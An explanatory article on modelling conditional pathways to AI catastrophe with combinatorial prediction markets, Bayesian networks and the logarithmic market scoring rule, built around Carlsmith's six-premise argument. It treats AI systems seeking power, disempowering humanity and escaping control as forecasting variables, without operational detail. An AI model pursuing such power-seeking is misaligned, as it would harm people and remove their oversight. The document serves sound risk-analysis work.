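# Using combinatorial forecasting systems to model conditional pathways to AI catastrophe

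## AI catastrophe as a set of linked probabilities

A combinatorial forecasting system collects forecasts on many related questions. It holds one consistent set of probabilities over all of them, and it lets people forecast any question on the assumption that others turn out a certain way. Some are prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and others combine forecasts made without betting. The questions can be about anything with a checkable answer, such as elections, science or business.

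Combinatorial forecasting systems seem well suited to arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. These arguments usually involve several events, each of which makes the next more likely, and two people who disagree about the conclusion may disagree about only one step.

### An argument with a number at every step

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the case for worry into six premises and gave each a probability. The report is about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070, loosely defined as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. It covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (science, military strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would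 gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
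| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith calls the numbers subjective and unstable. Using low and high estimates for every premise gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, in a post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in the "double-digit" range. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and does not depend on the six premises,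 so it is not a direct update of the 5%.

### Conditional and joint probabilities

Each figure in the middle column after the first is a conditional probability. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability of A on the assumption that B occurs:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2 is therefore 80% of the 65% of cases in which premise 1 holds, which makes 52% for the two together. Repeating the step for each further premise gives the chain rule:

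P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and so on for as many events as one likes. The rule is exact and holds for any events in any order. What can go wrong is the numbers people put into it.

Six yes-or-no questions have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of answers. The probabilities of all 64 make up the joint distribution. Every other probability about the questions can be calculated from it by adding and dividing. For example, P(A|B) is the total probability of the combinations in which A and B are both true, divided by the total probability of those in which B is true.

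Carlsmith's six probabilities give the likelihood that all six premises are true. For the other 63 combinations of true and false premises, they give only the likelihood that the chain first breaks at a given point: 35% at premise 1, 13% at premise 2, 31% at premise 3 and about 16% at the last three together. They don't show, for example, how likely a trillion-dollar failure is if the incentives turn out to be weak. This gap matters because catastrophe does not require all six premises. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes.

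*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses his argument as an example of a conjunctive model, in which disaster requires several conditions at once. The probability of disaster then can't exceed that of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the probability is at least that of the most likely condition. A full joint distribution can represent both kinds of route.

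### One cause behind several steps

Two events are independent if learning that one has occurred does not change the probability of the other, so that P(A|B) = P(A). Only then does multiplying their unconditional probabilities give the probability that both occur.

The steps toward an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be independent. One reason, which Carlsmith discusses at length, is that developers may race each other. Safety work takes time away from improving capabilities, so a developer that would otherwise have been careful may cut back on it to keep up, which gives its rivals reason to take more risk too. Carlsmith does not assume such a race will happen, since drug companies also compete to be first, yet regulation and liability seem to keep their standards up. But a race would affect at least three of his premises. It would make developers more willing to deploy systems that might be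 unsafe (premises 3 and 4) and put cautious developers at a disadvantage when they tried to contain the damage (premise 5).

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the arithmetic. Let A be "a leading company deploys a dangerous system" and B be "governments have no working way to shut such a system down". Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race, and that A and B each have an 80% chance if the race happens and a 20% chance if it does not, but are otherwise independent.

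- Overall, A has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, and so does B.
- Multiplying the two gives 25%.
- The correct probability that both occur is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%.

The difference arises because A is evidence of a race. If A happens, the probability of a race rises from 50% to 80%, so P(B|A) is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The chain rule then gives 0.5 × 0.68, which is 34% again. The error gets worse with more steps. For six such events, each 50% likely on its own, multiplying the individual probabilities gives less than 2%, while the true probability that all six occur is about 13%.

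Dependence can also work in the other direction. If an early, damaging failure frightened governments into acting, A would make B less likely and the plain product would be too high. Carlsmith expects such "warning shots", which is one reason he gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones having happened. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump needed to pass and given each a 50% probability. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. The two remaining stages, at 50% each, implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%.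 Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later stages by what he believed in August, rather than by what he would believe about a candidate who had kept winning until March. He added that even people who know the rule find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough when they are only imagining the surprise. People also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so dividing an event into more stages can make it look unlikely.

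One nomination is weak evidence for a general fallacy, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional and that he wanted to see more examples. Carlsmith points out that combining steps can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen. He tried his argument again with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He considered this a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

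Carlsmith correctly multiplied conditional probabilities, but we can't tell from the six numbers whether he adjusted each one enough for the steps before it. The numbers also don't include a probability for the race itself that someone could update after learning more about it.

### From a chain to a network

A Bayesian network represents the shared cause as a separate question. It is a diagram in which each question is a point, with arrows running to it from the questions that directly influence it, called its "parents". Each question has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' answers. In the example above, arrows run from the race to A and B. The race has one probability (50%), and A and B have two each (80% and 20%). Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of answers, so the tables together define the whole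 joint distribution.

This saves little for three questions. For thirty yes-or-no questions, the joint distribution has more than a billion entries, while a network in which no question has more than three parents needs at most 240 numbers. The network needs fewer numbers because the modeller leaves out arrows, and each omission is an assumption. Leaving out the arrow between A and B assumes that, for anyone who already knows whether there is a race, learning about A would not change the probability of B.

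In Carlsmith's argument, the race would become a seventh question with arrows to premises 3, 4 and 5. Each of those premises would then need separate probabilities with and without a race. This would take more work than filling in six numbers, but forecasters could respond to new evidence about the race by changing one entry and recalculating the probability of catastrophe.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised Bayesian networks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes two main advantages of using them. The networks can represent steps that depend on earlier steps, whereas some simpler models treat the steps as independent or nearly so. They also let modellers revise their estimates as test results and real incidents come in. But as networks grow, computation becomes hard and modellers need more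 tables of conditional probabilities, which experts struggle to estimate well.

The last of these difficulties is the most serious for catastrophes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for unprecedented events because, unlike regression models, they do not need a history of past disasters. Without that history, though, the numbers in the tables have to come largely from someone's judgment. A network also cannot always answer conditional questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an AI-assisted cyberattack as a set of tactics that must all succeed, and assumes a form of independence between them. The model gives the overall chance of a successful attack, but not the chance that one tactic succeeds if another has.

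### Prices and scores

A prediction market is one way to collect such judgments. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. When a contract costs 30 cents, someone who believes the event has a 40% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and buying pushes the price up. The price is therefore a rough forecast, here 30%, though fees, caution and the wait for payment also affect it. A market can also produce conditional forecasts by using called-off bets. In a called-off bet on A given B, the market cancels the bet and returns everyone's money if B does not occur.

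Carlsmith warned that his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, which needs questions that someone can settle. Traders could disagree, for example, over whether incentives had been "strong".

Organisers who do not want a market can ask for probabilities directly and score them afterwards. The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25. (Some studies add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

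The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects 0.21; by saying 90%, the same person would expect 0.25. Leave out the squaring and this no longer works. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best by saying 100%.

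The Brier score also barely penalizes some large relative errors about rare catastrophes. If the true probability of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 5% is five times too high but will on average score only 0.0016 worse than one who says 1%. It takes a very large number of such questions to tell the two forecasters apart. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) criticizes the Brier score on other grounds and argues for a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, but acknowledges that the two scores do not often differ much in practice. A logarithmic score also underlies the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a formula that an automated trader can use to set prices in a combinatorial market.

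### Markets and combined forecasts

Ordinary prediction markets treat each question separately. In *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson observed that most organisations using prediction markets had one market for each number they wanted to forecast, with several traders in each. A set of markets with no link between their prices is a flat market. In a combinatorial prediction market, people can bet on single events, on combinations of events and on one event given another, and all the prices must be consistent with one another. Hanson hoped that a few traders could then maintain a very large set of forecasts.

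Suppose a trader in the race example learns something that raises the probability of a race from 50% to 90%. In a flat market, only that price moves, and A and B stay at 50% until other traders notice. In a combinatorial market that stores the links, A and B both immediately rise to 74%, and the probability that both occur rises from 34% to 58%.

The other form of combinatorial forecasting system has no traders. Molly, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes how it might start with a single expert. The expert first puts some ultimate question U at 10%, then considers a related event O and estimates P(O), P(U|O) and the probability of U if O does not happen. If those estimates are 40%, 25% and 5%, the probability of U comes out at 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 13%, which differs from the original 10%. Molly treats the mismatch as a useful sign that thinking about O taught the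 expert something, but a combinatorial system has to settle on one answer. Conditional trees start from the same kind of judgments, and researchers build them by asking AI experts which earlier events would most change their minds.

When organisers combine several people's answers, the result also depends on whether they average or multiply first. Suppose one forecaster gives P(A) = 90% and P(B|A) = 90%, and another gives 10% for both. Their probabilities for A and B together are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But if the organisers average P(A) and P(B|A) first and then multiply, they get 50% × 50% = 25%. They therefore have to choose a method and defend it. A market, if it can attract traders, avoids that choice because every trader works on the same set of prices.

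The value of any trial of these systems depends on whether the links make forecasts more accurate than separate questions would, whether enough people trade or forecast on each link, and whether specialists contribute what they know.

Links do not guarantee accuracy, because a wrong link spreads errors from one forecast to others. If a race had no effect on A and B, the move to 74% would have made two good forecasts worse. There may also be too few traders to examine every link, since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of questions: a hundred questions make 4,950 pairs. A neglected link keeps its starting number, or the one its only trader gave it.

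Specialists matter because nobody knows every part of the chain equally well. Carlsmith took his 65% for premise 1 from a forecast that his report does not argue for, invited readers to substitute their own numbers, and admitted that he had not thought much about premise 6. In principle, a combinatorial system would let an engineer supply one of these numbers and a political scientist another, without either needing a view on the rest. But knowing a subject is a different skill from assigning good probabilities to it. Molly reads the research on forecasting tournaments as showing that skilled generalists with shallow knowledge often beat experts with deep knowledge. Molly compares the experts to farmers, who understand crops far better than futures traders but do not seem to be any better at trading them.

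## How an automated market maker prices conditional forecasts

### Thin markets

In an ordinary prediction market, as on a stock exchange, someone who wants to buy a contract has to find someone who wants to sell it at the same time and at a price both accept. These matches rarely happen in a thin market, which has few traders. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person has information about an event and all the others know they have none. Nobody takes the other side of the bet, so the price never reflects the information.

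Adding traders does not fully solve this problem. If two traders care only about money, each should wonder why the other wants to bet, since whatever one gains the other loses. People bet more in real markets than this reasoning implies, perhaps because they are irrational or like to show off what they know. Hanson doubted that organisers could attract much more betting without drawing it away from other markets.

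Chen, Fortnow and colleagues point out in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that combinations worsen the shortage of trading partners by dividing traders' attention among an exponential number of outcomes. A market that only matches buyers with sellers may then find no trades at all. For example, the chance of an AI catastrophe given a certain capability might interest only a handful of people, most of whom agree with one another.

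Scoring rules avoid the problem, because an organiser can pay a single person for a forecast. But when several people give different forecasts, someone has to combine them. Hanson's market scoring rule solves this by joining scoring rules with markets. The system always shows one current set of probabilities. Anyone may replace it with a new one and collect the score that the new forecast earns, if they agree to pay the score earned by the forecast they replaced. This is an ordinary scoring rule when there is one participant, and when there are many it becomes an automated market maker, a program that will trade with anyone at any time at a stated price. A sponsor covers the program's losses, so informed traders can expect to profit without finding someone willing to lose to them.

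### The logarithmic rule

The LMSR is the version that uses the logarithmic score. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to x receives

b × ln(x/p)

if the event occurs, and b × ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) if it does not. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and b is the liquidity parameter. A negative amount is a loss.

Suppose b is 100 points and three traders in turn move a forecast from 50% to 80%, back down to 60% and then up to 90%. If the event occurs, the first gains 47 points, the second loses 29 and the third gains 41. The total is 59 points, the same as one trader would have gained by moving the forecast directly from 50% to 90%. The sponsor's loss therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between.

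Trading platforms often present the same rule as the sale of shares. To move an event from 50% to 60%, a trader buys 40.5 shares that each pay 1 point if the event occurs. The price rises during the purchase, and the shares cost 22.3 points in total. If the event occurs, the trader's profit is 18.2 points, which is 100 × ln(0.6/0.5). *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) favors letting people change the probability directly, which it calls an edit. It suggests that edits may suit specialists who are used to thinking about probabilities rather than share prices.

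Because the logarithmic score is proper, a trader who trades only once maximizes their expected score by moving the probability to the value they believe. Traders who plan to trade again might do better by misleading others first. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues report that honesty is still an equilibrium (no trader gains by being the only one to depart from it) if the traders' private information is independent given the true outcome. Two employees of an AI company who had seen the same unpublished test results would not meet that condition.

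### A bet on catastrophe given a capability

The same rule prices conditional forecasts. Let A be "AI can run a research lab unaided" and C be "AI catastrophe". Suppose b is again 100 and the market gives P(A) = 50%, P(C|A) = 10% and P(C|not A) = 1%. A trader who thinks 10% is too low raises P(C|A) to 20%.

| Combination | Before the edit | After the edit | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 5% | 10% | +69.3 |
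| A without C | 45% | 40% | −11.8 |
| C without A | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Neither | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0 |

Each payment is 100 × ln(after/before). If A never happens, the trader neither gains nor loses, so this is a called-off bet. The overall probability of catastrophe rises from 5.5% to 10.5%, while P(A) stays at 50%.

*Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments* (Chen, Goel and Pennock, 2008) shows how to build such a bet out of ordinary shares. In this case the trader buys 69.3 shares that pay on "A and C" and sells the market maker 11.8 shares that pay on "A without C". The sale covers the cost of the purchase, so at the start the trader puts down only a deposit of 11.8 points, which is lost only if A happens without C.

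*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that when there are three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic scoring rule guarantees that a bet on C given A leaves P(A) unchanged. The table illustrates why. A payment of b × ln(after/before) is zero only if the probability has not changed, so the combinations on which the trader takes no risk must keep their old probabilities. Under the Brier score, the payment for one combination also depends on the probabilities of all the others, so a bet that pays nothing when A fails can still shift P(A).

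Hanson calls this property modularity, and it means that specialists who edit separate links do not have to correct one another's numbers afterwards. Other forecasts do change. In this example, the probability that AI could already run a lab, given that a catastrophe happens, rises from 91% to 95%, because a larger share of catastrophes now comes by that route.

### Why the later steps pay so little

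Suppose a trader moves a conditional probability from p to x because x is what he or she believes. If the condition holds, the expected reward is b times

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the relative entropy of the two forecasts. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. If the condition fails, the reward is zero, so overall

expected reward = b × P(condition) × relative entropy

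where P(condition) is the trader's own probability for the condition. In the example, the relative entropy is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044, and the expected reward is 100 × 0.5 × 0.044 = 2.2 points.

The probability of the condition shrinks with every step of a chain. Carlsmith gives a 5.4% chance that the first five of his premises all hold. A philosopher might accept that figure but think Carlsmith's sixth premise, that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, should be given a probability of 80% instead of 95%. Making that edit has an expected reward of about 0.8 points, compared with 14 for the same correction to a question with no conditions. The philosopher must also set aside 17.2 points to cover a possible loss, and in about 95% of cases the market returns them because the condition fails.

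Traders earn even less for small corrections. In the lab example, a trader who moved P(C|A) from 10% to 12% would expect to earn about 0.1 points, less than a twentieth of the reward for moving it to 20%. A specialist's knowledge of one link may well justify only a correction of that size.

The sponsor can make these bets more attractive by raising b. Raising the philosopher's expected reward to 14 points would require increasing b from 100 to about 1,850, which would increase the sponsor's possible losses by the same factor.

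### What the sponsor can lose

Take a market on n yes-or-no questions that starts with all 2ⁿ combinations of answers equally likely. The sponsor's worst case is that traders push the true combination from its starting probability, 1/2ⁿ, all the way to 100%. The payments then add up to

b × ln(2ⁿ) = n × b × ln 2

For thirty questions and b = 100, the maximum loss is 2,079 points. Thirty separate LMSR markets with the same b, each starting at 50%, could lose up to 69.3 points each, for the same total, so allowing bets on combinations does not raise the maximum loss. A sponsor with a budget of 10,000 points for thirty questions can set b as high as about 481.

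Few sponsors would want to start the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%. Hanson showed that sponsors minimise their expected cost by starting the market at their own beliefs. That cost is then at most b times the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its uncertainty. For the two questions about the lab and the catastrophe, this limit is 88 points, compared with 139 from a uniform start. Separate markets on the same questions would raise the limit to 91, because the sponsor would also pay for information that the link between the questions already provides.

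Giving an unlikely outcome a low starting probability increases the amount the market maker could lose if that outcome happens. For example, if a market starts the combination of A and C at 5% and both happen, the market maker could lose 300 points to traders.

### Why exact prices are hard to compute

The subsidy grows in proportion to the number of questions, but the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no question and passes a trillion at forty. Hanson's early design stored a probability and each trader's balance for every combination. He estimated that it could handle about a dozen questions with a handful of possible answers each.

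A cleverer program cannot always avoid the counting. In a new market where all combinations are equally likely, the correct price of a bet is the share of combinations in which it wins. Anyone who could calculate that price could therefore use it to count the winning combinations. Chen, Goel and Pennock use this argument to show that pricing is "#P-hard", meaning at least as hard as a large family of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Pricing is this hard even when the only bets allowed are lists of the form "X or Y happens, and Y or Z happens", and so on.

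Chen, Fortnow and colleagues found the same difficulty in a horse race where people can bet only that a given horse finishes in a given position. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that pricing is #P-hard for a family of market makers other than the LMSR, even when every bet involves only two events.

These results are about the worst case. A market can still calculate exact prices if its questions depend on one another in a simple enough pattern.

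### Storing the prices in a network

A set of market prices is a joint distribution, so a Bayesian network can store it. Laskey and colleagues describe a group of 18 linked questions about sea ice, fisheries and biodiversity. Listing the probability of every combination of answers would take more than 200 billion numbers, while a network would take about 1,500.

The program also has to update the network after each edit, usually with the junction tree algorithm, which first regroups the questions into overlapping clusters. In the earlier example, a race between AI developers makes both the deployment of a dangerous system and a failure to shut it down more likely. Suppose that catastrophe depends on those two events. The program then does the following.

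1. It links any two questions that are parents of the same question, and drops the arrowheads. Deployment and shutdown failure gain a link here, since both are parents of catastrophe.
2. It adds links until every loop of four or more questions has a shortcut across it. The new link already provides one.
3. It collects the questions into clusters whose members are all linked to one another. There are two: race, deployment and shutdown failure; and deployment, shutdown failure and catastrophe.
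4. It arranges the clusters in a tree and gives each a table of probabilities.

The probability of any complete combination is the product of the matching entries in the cluster tables, divided by the entries for the questions that neighbouring clusters share.

When a trader raises the probability of a race from 50% to 90%, the chance in the first table that deployment and shutdown failure occur together rises from 34% to 58%, as before. The program multiplies the matching entries in the second table by 58/34. If catastrophe has a 30% chance when both events occur and no chance otherwise, its overall probability rises from 10.2% to 17.4%. In a larger tree, the program passes the change from cluster to cluster in the same way.

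The amount of computation depends mainly on the largest cluster. Laskey and colleagues define treewidth as the number of questions in that cluster (many textbooks subtract one). A cluster of ten yes-or-no questions needs a table of 1,024 entries, a cluster of twenty needs more than a million, and a cluster of fifty needs about a million billion. Adding clusters of the same size increases the computation only in proportion to the number of clusters.

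Some structures for a network about AI risk require much more computation than others. A question about an AI race can influence every other question while adding at most one question to each cluster, so a common cause requires relatively little computation. A catastrophe question with twenty direct causes requires far more, because step 1 links all twenty causes to one another and puts them in a cluster of 21 questions with about two million entries. The modeller can avoid this by grouping causes under intermediate questions, such as whether a dangerous system escapes control, if the grouping fairly describes how the causes work.

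### Bets that do not fit the diagram

Chen, Goel and Pennock were the first to use a Bayesian network to price a market of this kind, for a knockout tournament. The arrows in a pricing network need not represent causes. In theirs, they run backwards in time, from the final towards the first round, because ordinary bets on the winners would change the structure of a network whose arrows ran forwards.

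*Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock and Xia, 2011) extended the method to other subjects and identified which bets leave a diagram intact, calling them structure-preserving. Any bet whose questions all belong to one cluster is structure-preserving, and the program can update the probabilities quickly once they are in network form.

They also proved that even a bet on a single question can require a new link in a network where two parents of a question are not linked. Suppose two safeguards fail independently, each with a probability of 50%, and a disaster happens exactly when both fail. The disaster then has a probability of 25%. If a trader raises it to 50%, both safeguards now fail together half the time. The other three combinations split the remaining 50% equally, which makes each safeguard 67% likely to fail. If the safeguards were still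 independent, they would fail together only 44% of the time. The bet on the disaster has made them dependent, so the network needs a link between them to store the result. Step 1 of the junction tree method adds that link in advance.

In the network with the race, a trader can edit the chance of catastrophe given deployment, because both questions belong to one cluster. The chance of catastrophe given a race is a more natural thing to have a view on, but no cluster contains both questions, so the trader cannot edit it directly. Researchers have proposed several ways round this:

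- The market maker can add the missing link. Here that creates one cluster of four questions, with 16 entries. In SciCast, a public market on science and technology, Laskey and colleagues set a minimum size for such edits, which rose with the treewidth.
- Pennock and Xia suggest keeping the diagram and using the closest approximation to the bet that fits it. Laskey and colleagues considered a similar idea and decided against it, because the trader could end up holding bets that he or she never meant to make.
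- Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, also suggest translating a distant assumption into nearby ones. The trader would assume a race, see what this implied for deployment and shutdown, and then edit the chance of catastrophe given those.

Removing links is harder. A missing link represents exact independence, and traders seeking profit have no reason to adjust the probabilities until they match it exactly. Some existing holdings may also no longer fit the smaller network. The market still pays them out correctly in the end, but traders can't use them to back new bets until then. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the system could remove weak links itself and absorb the cost.

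### Staking the same points twice

A market maker must also make sure that traders can pay if they lose. Otherwise a trader could bet everything on one answer, collect if it came true and go bankrupt if it did not. A simple solution is to take the possible loss on each bet as a deposit, but this can tie up more points than the trader could lose across all their bets.

Laskey and colleagues give the example of someone with $10 who spends $7 on a security that pays $10 if A happens and $3 on one that pays $10 if A does not happen. This person is certain to get $10 back but has nothing left to bet with until the question closes. Asset reuse lets them bet that $10 again immediately.

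The saving grows when a trader bets on one event under many conditions. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues consider nine conditions, exactly one of which will come true. The conditions could be nine periods in which a certain AI capability might first appear, with the trader betting on catastrophe given each of them. If each called-off bet costs 10 cents, the trader has to put up 90 cents without asset reuse, although eight of the bets are certain to return their 10 cents. With reuse, the trader needs only 10 cents. Forecasts about AI can take decades to settle, so without reuse a trader could run out of points long before making all the forecasts they wanted to make.

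To allow this, the program has to know the least a trader could end up with. Before an edit of P(C|A), it finds the trader's lowest possible balance in two cases: m₁ if A and C both happen, and m₂ if A happens without C. The trader may then choose any new probability between

p × e^(−m₁/b) and 1 − (1 − p) × e^(−m₂/b)

where p is the current probability and e is about 2.718. At the lower limit, the trader would be left with nothing in the worst case where C happens, and at the upper limit with nothing in the worst case where it does not. In the lab example, a trader who starts with 100 points can move P(C|A) from 10% to anywhere between 3.7% and 67%. The same 100 points are also fully available for an edit of P(C|not A), because A cannot both happen and fail to happen.

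*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, by Sun, Hanson and colleagues, shows how the tree used to compute prices can also find a trader's lowest balance among a billion combinations. Under the LMSR, balances change with the logarithm of the probabilities, so as long as every edit stays within a cluster, the program can divide a trader's balance into cluster tables just as it divides the joint distribution. It then runs almost the same algorithm it uses for prices, taking minimums instead of sums.

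### How large a network can be

Sun and colleagues generated random networks of 30 to 960 yes-or-no questions and timed how long each network was locked while the program updated it. Updates were fast at a treewidth of 10 and noticeably slower at 20, while the number of questions had little effect. They also simulated 100 traders on a medical network of 37 questions with a treewidth of 4, where each update took 0.3 seconds. The program rejected any edit that arrived during an update, which was about 1% of edits at two a minute, 4% at eight a minute and 14% at thirty. A market on AI risk would probably receive edits at closer to the lowest of these rates, so speed should not be an obstacle for a similar network.

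Giving every trader a private copy of the whole tree wastes memory, since most traders bet on only a few questions. Laskey and colleagues compared this approach with two that store only the questions each trader has bet on. They simulated knockout tournaments of 16 to 64 teams, with 30 traders making 240 trades, and ran the simulation 50 times. On average, the private copies took about eight times as long to process as the better of the two alternatives and used about six times as much memory. Both gaps widened as the tournaments grew.

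The other alternative scales poorly for chained arguments like Carlsmith's. It finds a trader's lowest balance by checking every combination of answers to the questions that the trader's different bets have in common. If someone edits each step of a chain given the step before it, nearly every question appears in two bets, and after twenty such edits the program has more than a million combinations to check. The better method avoids this by building a small junction tree out of the trader's own bets. The weaker method was still good enough for SciCast, which very rarely had to fall back on an approximation.

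Laskey and colleagues say their approach easily supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000. The main limit is therefore how densely the questions are connected. In *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that an ordinary laptop could handle a thousand questions at a treewidth of ten in a fraction of a second. He admitted that the best available answers don't fit a network of low treewidth. A commenter worried that on a subject like US elections, where almost everything affects everything else, traders would use up the permitted links and leave a very odd model. The same could happen with AI, where company strategy, regulation, public opinion and technical progress all influence one another.

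### Sampling and constraints

A market maker can approximate prices instead of limiting the network. In Monte Carlo pricing, the program draws many random combinations of answers from the current distribution and counts how often a bet wins. Laskey and colleagues cite Predictalot, a public market on the US college basketball tournament, as an example.

The method is least precise for rare events. In 10,000 independent draws, an event with a 1% chance turns up about 100 times, give or take 10. An event with a 0.1% chance turns up about 10 times, give or take 3, so the price is often wrong by a third. Conditions reduce the sample further. For example, only about 540 of the 10,000 draws would satisfy Carlsmith's first five premises. The program can draw rare combinations more often and then correct for the oversampling, but this requires identifying those combinations first.

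Errors in prices can also cost the sponsor more than the loss limit of n × b × ln 2, which assumes exact prices. Hanson warned in 2003 that if traders noticed a pattern in the errors, they could buy at prices that were too low, sell an equivalent set of bets at the right price and repeat this indefinitely. He thought such patterns might be hard to find and not worth much, but recognized that this might not reassure a sponsor. He suggested running several small market makers with overlapping questions, each with exact prices and its own loss limit. Traders, or the system itself, would profit by removing any price differences between the market makers, and the sponsor could never lose more than the sum of the limits.

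A market maker designed by Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock in 2012, and used for a US election market that year, also starts from simpler markets. People can bet on any combination. The program checks for prices that break certain linear constraints, such as the rule that "A and C" can't be more likely than A, and makes trades to correct them.

Constraints of this kind catch contradictions but can miss weaker connections. Suppose there are separate markets on A, at 50%, and on "A and C", at 5%. If bad news for AI developers cuts A to 3%, the prices contradict each other and the program has to adjust them. If A falls only to 10%, the prices violate no constraint and "A and C" can stay at 5%. The implied chance of catastrophe given A then rises from 10% to 50%, although nobody has bet on that change. A full combinatorial market would have kept this chance at 10% and lowered "A and C" to 1%. The designers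 can add constraints to pass on more information, but this requires more computation.

### Whether a crowd can share one diagram

Suppose a group of AI experts agrees on a network's arrows and disagrees only about the probabilities. Pennock and Wellman (2013) proved in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* that no reasonable method of combining the experts' probabilities can always preserve those arrows.

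No method of combining people's beliefs into one forecast can meet all four of the following requirements. If everyone holds the same beliefs, the result should match them. No single person should dictate the result. The relative probability of two combinations of outcomes should depend only on what people think of those two combinations. If everyone agrees that two questions are independent, they should stay independent in the result.

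Plain averaging fails the last one. In one of their examples, two people agree that two events are independent. One gives both events 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. The average probability that both occur is 36.5%, but multiplying the average probabilities of the two events gives 35.75%. This small difference may be reasonable, because if the first event occurs, that is some evidence the second person is the better forecaster, and the second person also gives the other event a higher probability. The effect could be large among people who forecast AI, since someone who expects one safeguard to fail often expects the others to fail too.

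Combining the tables entry by entry has a different fault. If an organiser asks experts to fill in the tables of a risk network and averages each entry, the headline probability depends partly on which way someone drew the arrows. Pennock and Wellman average two people's networks in which one event has an arrow to another, and get a 30% chance that both occur. When they reverse the arrow in each network and recalculate the tables so that neither person's beliefs change, the averaged tables give 33%. They prove that every method that works on one table at a time has this kind of problem, unless it lets one person dictate the result or ignores unanimous agreement.

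The logarithmic opinion pool works better. It multiplies people's probabilities for each complete combination of answers, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If everyone agrees that two events are independent, and the model contains only those two, the pool keeps them independent. In larger models, it preserves any agreement that a question does not depend on the rest of the network once its neighbours' answers are known. However, it can still make two causes of the same effect dependent when everyone agrees they are independent.

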